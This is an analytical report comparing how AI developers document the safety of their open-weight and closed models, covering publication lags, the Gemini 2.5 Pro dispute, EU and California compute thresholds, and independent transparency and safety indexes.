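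A rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token gives a rough estimate of the other models' training compute. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, would need at least 54 trillion tokens of training data to reach the EU's threshold. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time and would need about 40 trillion, which is plausible, since Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 33.6 trillion. But Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Reinforcement learning and other later training also count towards the total, so it could still exceed that threshold, but this seems unlikely. If it doesn't, California's law, which has the clearest deadline, doesn't cover what Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model.

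Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, which has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free. Under the European Commission's guidance, a licence that restricts commercial use doesn't count as free and open-source, so Meta probably can't claim the exemption even if the model is below the threshold.

### The lags

| Model | Released | Document | Published | Lag in days |
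|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (open) | 8 January 2025, on Hugging Face | Technical report | December 2024 | 8 to 38 days early |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card | 16 April 2025 | 6 + 16 = 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 25 March 2025 | Longer report | Late June 2025 | 6 + 30 + 31 + (21 to 30) = 88 to 97 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | April 2025 | Safety report | None planned | – |
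| gpt-oss (open) | 5 August 2025 | Model card and retraining study | 5 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 7 August 2025 | System card | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 2 April 2026 | Model card | 2 April 2026 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 2 April 2026 | Technical report | July 2026 | 28 + 31 + 30 + (1 to 31) = 90 to 120 |
| Muse Spark (closed) | 8 April 2026 | Safety report | 28 April 2026 | 28 − 8 = 20 |
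| Muse Spark 1.1 (closed) | 9 July 2026 | Evaluation report | 9 July 2026 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open (open) | 15 October 2026 | Model card | 15 October 2026 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open (open) | 15 October 2026 | Full evaluation report | Apparently not by 6 December 2026 | 16 + 30 + 6 = 52 so far |

Every open model in the table came out with a safety document. The long waits for open models are all for a second, fuller document. How much a wait matters depends on what the later document adds. Google's July report on Gemma 4 contained no new safety results, so readers lost little by waiting for it. The Muse Spark Open report should matter more, because Meta assumed in its earlier reports that users had no access to the weights.

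Meta promised the full report on Muse Spark Open "soon" but appears not to have published it by 6 December 2026. It had published its report on the closed Muse Spark 1.1 the day that model was released.

The 20-day lag for the first Muse Spark is not certain. On launch day, 8 April, Meta used the present tense to say that the safety report "details the specific evaluations" behind its finding on loss of control. But The Decoder reported at the time that a full report was still to come, and the report's cover is dated 28 April. Readers at launch had Meta's conclusions, but probably not the scores behind them.

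Dates on model cards can also mislead. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a new size of Gemma 4 on 3 June, 62 days after the date on the family's model card. That date has not changed, so it doesn't show when Google documented the newer model.

### OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss

Documentation can come out on the day of release, a lag of zero, even when the release itself was delayed. Sam Altman announced in March 2025 that OpenAI would release its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July the company postponed the release indefinitely, and Altman said the models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August together with the model card and the hostile-retraining study by Wallace and colleagues.

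OpenAI delayed the model instead of the documents. That is the better choice for open weights, because the company could still have kept the weights private if the extra tests had shown a serious problem.

Four months earlier, OpenAI had said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, a closed model. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, point out that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

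OpenAI's reason fits the wording of the White House pledge, which covers only models that advance the state of the art. OpenAI could have skipped the gpt-oss report for the same reason, since o3 was stronger than that model too. Instead, it published one of its most thorough severe-risk assessments, so the open model got much more documentation than a closed one from the same year.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

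Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card at the time, and on 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune the documents were "forthcoming".

On 9 April, when the company had still not published a card, Nolan and Kahn reported that it seemed to have broken its White House, G7 and Seoul pledges. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told them that such failures were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports. If they couldn't meet even their most basic commitments, he said, they were releasing models too quickly. He wanted lawmakers to set transparency rules that companies could not avoid. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the situation to selling a car or plane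 before looking into its safety.

Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, but it did not satisfy Bankston, who saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". The card left out key results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. Bankston suggested that Google might have released the model before it finished testing and might still be testing it. Alternatively, he suggested, Google might have finished testing but adopted a policy of withholding results until the model, which it still called a "preview", was available to all its users.

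Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised a more detailed technical report when the final version became fully available, and said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out later versions fine-tuned for subjects such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

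The longer report followed in late June, but the argument continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, published by the activist group PauseAI. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, it called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and complained that the "minimal" card had no substantive detail on outside evaluations. The letter asked Google to do three things:

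- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
- publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for every future release;
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies treated the commitments as optional. Google replied that it stood by its reporting and its testing, including outside tests, and that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

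Google's denial is easiest to defend on the wording of the pledges, because they set no deadline and Google did eventually publish a card and a longer report. It is harder to defend on the purpose of the pledges, because a report published three weeks after the model's release can't help people decide whether to use the model before then. The pledge also calls for the results of adversarial testing, which Bankston said were missing from the card.

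The "preview" label is a weak defense for Google, because people could use the model through Google's AI Studio, with some limits, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. Other companies have documented previews in full. Weiss (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 as a public preview with no date for a full release, yet the evaluation report came out the same day.

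Google later published its reports faster, releasing a separate severe-risk report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it launched the model. Both the criticism and the new laws may have contributed. The EU's rules had begun to apply in August, and California's were due to take effect in January.

### Which gaps drew complaints

The Fortune articles on Gemini 2.5 Pro criticise the documentation of four releases. Three are closed: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's Deep Research, a research tool whose system card appeared weeks after the product. The fourth, Llama 4, is open. Nolan describes its card as about as brief and limited as Google's, and says AI safety researchers also criticised it. The complaint about Llama 4 concerned the card's lack of detail rather than its timing.

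This small sample comes from one publication and two reporters, and the same expert appears in both April articles. It suggests that critics in 2025 paid most attention to prominent new models. They criticized Llama 4, Meta's flagship, even though it was open. They also noticed the missing report for GPT-4.1, a closed model, even though it was not OpenAI's most capable.

Late documents for open models seem to have attracted much less attention. The wait for Google's technical report on Gemma 4 was at least as long as most of the wait for the full Gemini 2.5 Pro report, and possibly a month longer. Neither that delay nor the missing report on Muse Spark Open appears to have prompted a similar press campaign or letter from lawmakers.

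Late documentation for a closed flagship doesn't always attract protest either. If the date on its cover is right, Meta's report on Muse Spark followed the launch only two days faster than Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did, yet there seems to have been no comparable dispute. On launch day, Meta published some conclusions and promised a detailed report, while Google released no safety document and was slow to explain why. Meta's report was also more than 150 pages long, so it was less open to the complaint made about Google's six-page card.

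Critics also had less to object to in the Gemma and Muse Spark Open releases, because both models had a card from the first day and neither clearly fell under the 2023 and 2024 pledges. A report that Google seems to have broken a promise to the White House is a much stronger story than a report that Meta has not yet published the second of two documents.

Interest in new open models also tends to centre on performance. Lambert describes Meta releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open before two competitors, Reflection and Mistral, could release the weights of models they had just announced. A company in such a race has a commercial reason to publish the weights as soon as they are ready and finish the documentation afterwards. There is no evidence that this is why Meta's report is late, but Bankston and Wachter blamed the same pressure for late reports on closed models.

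The British lawmakers' request for a set timeline would suit open models even better than closed ones. Meta said only "soon", which sets no date after which the report would be overdue. Developers can't recall open weights, so the deadline for reports on open models would have to be the day of release at the latest, and preferably earlier.

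## How independent scorers rate the documents

EU law requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model, whether open or closed. Every developer fills in the same template, so the summaries can be compared directly, which is seldom true of voluntary safety documents. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has graded 64 summaries, including those for Gemma 4, Muse Spark and Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-2.

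These grades concern training content, not safety tests, so a developer could earn the top grade without having tested its model at all. The template's most safety-related question is about removing illegal content from the training data.

### Training-data summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's approach, which gives each summary two scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether readers can find, understand and act on the information, as an author might when checking whether a company used their books.

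The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* contains 242 questions, which the researchers weighted from 1 to 25 by how important they judged each one. A score of 60% earns a C+, 50% a C, 40% a D+ and 25% a D. The researchers assume an entry is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, so a false but well-written summary could score well.

The scores below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. Each pair lists transparency first and usefulness second, both in percent.

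| Firm | Open model | Score | Closed model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4 | 61 / 53 | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 / 53 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | 53 / 49 | Muse Spark | 53 / 48 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 63 / 39 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 70 / 50 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 32 / 24 | MAI-Image-2 | 70 / 46 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | No summary found | GPT-6 Astra | 66 / 47 |

Google's summaries for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro received almost equal scores because the lab found only minimal differences between them. Where the template asks for a list of large public datasets, Google wrote only that they cover sectors such as education, government, law and research. That section scored about 7% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The graded version of the Gemma 4 summary is dated 31 July 2026, 120 days after the model's release and two days before the EU could start issuing fines.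 It earned 59.5% for transparency in August, a C, and a small revision has since raised it to a C+, so summaries with different letter grades can differ only slightly.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes Google for routinely publishing one document for a whole family of models, even when it trained those models in significantly different ways. Equal scores therefore show that Google treats its open and closed lines alike on this form, but not that it describes either one well.

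Meta's two summaries also score almost the same. Their weakest section, on synthetic data (training material generated by another AI model), scored 15% for transparency and zero for usefulness in both. This weakness matters more for Glimmer, because Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs. In its *Muse Spark* (2026) evaluation, the AI Accountability Lab also marked Meta down for putting some key information on other web pages.

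Microsoft is the only one of the four firms whose closed models score clearly higher than its open ones. Phi-4's summary has the lowest scores of all 64, but the model came out before the duty took effect, and older models have until 2027 to comply. Microsoft's open vision model from March 2026 is a fairer comparison. It trails the closed MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by seven points on transparency and 11 on usefulness. It does worst on data processing, the section that includes the question about illegal content, with 15% for transparency and 0% for usefulness, compared with 75% and 26% for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

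According to the AI Accountability Lab's *MAI-Image-2* (2026) evaluation, Microsoft published the model's summary on the day of release but answered some key questions only in general terms. MAI-Image-2 is a poor comparison for Phi because an image generator needs different training data from a language model. The lab is still evaluating the summaries for MAI-Thinking-1 and Phi-4-reasoning, which would be a better comparison.

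The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none. The list is preliminary, and summaries are hard to find. For example, OpenAI keeps its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The list also includes closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 14 Google models listed, only DiffusionGemma belongs to the Gemma line. Missing summaries are therefore not specific to open models.

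Open weights do not guarantee a good summary. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 90% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while the one for DeepSeek-V4, also an open model, scored 43% and 41%.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads a broader index, whose latest edition dates from December 2025. Its researchers check whether a company has disclosed each of 100 items about a model's development, properties and use, and award a point for each one disclosed. The items include energy use, data labour and usage policies as well as risk evaluations. In CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, Google earns a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can opt out.

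*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives Google 41 points, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The average for all 13 companies is 41. The index does not include Microsoft. Google's score fell by six points from 2024, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. Stricter scoring may explain part of the decline, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the researchers made several items harder to satisfy.

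Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores each company only on its flagship model: Gemini 2.5 for Google, o3 for OpenAI and Llama 4 for Meta. The scores for Google and OpenAI therefore cover closed models and leave out their open ones, Gemma and gpt-oss. Meta's score covers an open model.

Companies with open flagship models averaged about 50 points, compared with 35 for those with closed flagships, but this lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three companies with open flagships, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30, less than the closed group. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, as does Writer, which has a closed flagship and came second overall. Their customers may explain these companies' openness about documentation better than whether they release weights.

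Releasing weights can still raise a score without any added safety reporting. In the 2023 first edition, developers with open flagship models generally scored higher, often because they disclosed more about data, labour and computing power. The 2025 edition has nine items on computing. OpenAI published the computing time for gpt-oss-120b but not for GPT-5. If the researchers had scored gpt-oss instead of o3, OpenAI might have gained points for that disclosure, even though computing time doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

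### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and sent companies a survey, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. This index does not cover Microsoft either.

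| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall points | 2.01 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| Overall grade | C | C | D+ |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Information sharing | B− | B− | D+ |

The institute's text at one point calls OpenAI's overall grade a C+, which 2.28 points nearly reaches.

Risk assessment, the area closest to safety reporting, covers tests for dangerous abilities, how hard the developer tried to draw those abilities out, trials with human participants, and outside testing. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. The institute places Google slightly behind because its model cards are less detailed, and notes that Meta left out tests for manipulation. None of the nine companies had run a trial measuring how much its flagship helps people cause harm. Meta ran such a trial in 2024 for Llama 3.1, an open model, but this part of the index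 covers only current flagships.

The information-sharing grade is a weaker guide to the documents than readers might expect from its name. Two of its ten indicators cover published system prompts and descriptions of intended behaviour, but others cover a company's lobbying and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could therefore publish excellent safety reports and still lose marks for opposing that ban.

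Releasing a model's weights can lower a company's score. One indicator is whether the developer prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which nobody can yet do reliably for downloadable weights.

### What a company's grade can hide

Google's C+ for risk assessment (2.3 points) is based on its flagship model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which it has published severe-risk results. It has published none for its open model, Gemma 4. The panel gave an F to four companies that had published little or nothing it could assess. If the panel graded Gemma 4 separately by the same standard, Google would get a C+ for its closed models and an F for its open ones.

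Averaging the two scores would give (2.3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.15, between a D and a D+. Only separate grades would show the difference, because a company with two equally poor reports could get the same average. Google could currently publish a full severe-risk report on Gemma, or delete the safety section from Gemma's model card, without affecting what this part of the index measures.

Meta's improvement is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The company rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, and the institute credits it with more internal and external testing. Between those editions, Meta had also replaced an open flagship with a closed one and published its long report on Muse Spark. The higher grade reflects better reporting on a closed model, not on the downloadable Llama models.

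### Studies of safety reporting itself

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded only how developers reported chemical and biological tests. They applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases, two of them independently graded the reporting of each test, then all three settled the differences. They also invited the companies to object.

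The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for the long-form biology questions. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Every report missed the same seven criteria, which include giving a sample question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and saying what result would have changed the conclusion.

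The missing details affect how dangerous a model looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI used an easier version of a virology test than the test's designers recommend, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the recommended version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that didn't show up on the easier version.

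All three models are closed. Reed and colleagues selected one report per company and required enough detail to grade, which would exclude Gemma 4. A study that selects reports this way can find gaps in detailed reports, but it leaves out models with no report to grade.

Research on open models has used cruder measures. Chae and colleagues found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 of the 500 model cards they examined. They also found a higher density of safety words in cards from Meta and Google than in cards for Alibaba's Qwen, though some of those words may come from disclaimers. Casper and colleagues recorded how much developers wrote about selecting training data for safety. They found a paragraph each for gpt-oss and Phi-4 and one to three sentences for Gemma 3.

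Ulurmak and Kurban compared four closed models with six open ones. On one measure, some open models resisted attacks better than all four closed ones, but rankings differed on other measures, including governance. The researchers had to estimate 13 of the 70 underlying values, and the comparison mixes models from different developers.

### Do the scorers agree?

The scorers agree more about Meta's rank than about the order of Google and OpenAI. Meta ranks last of the three in both company indexes and on the transparency of its training summaries, though its summaries are rated slightly more useful than OpenAI's. OpenAI ranks above Google in the AI Safety Index, on the transparency of its summaries and in the STREAM study. Google ranks above OpenAI in the Stanford index and on the usefulness of its summaries. Such differences are unsurprising, since a company can be open about its training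 data and vague about its biological tests, or the reverse.

None of these rankings shows whether a company reports less about the safety of its open models. No published study appears to have graded the safety reporting of an open and a closed model from the same developer against one detailed standard. STREAM would be suitable for grading gpt-oss and GPT-5, since OpenAI published biology results for both. The gpt-oss card would earn credit for including the number of questions in most of the tests and human experts' scores. It would probably lose credit for omitting the score that would have led OpenAI to rate the model High, which OpenAI also declined to give METR.
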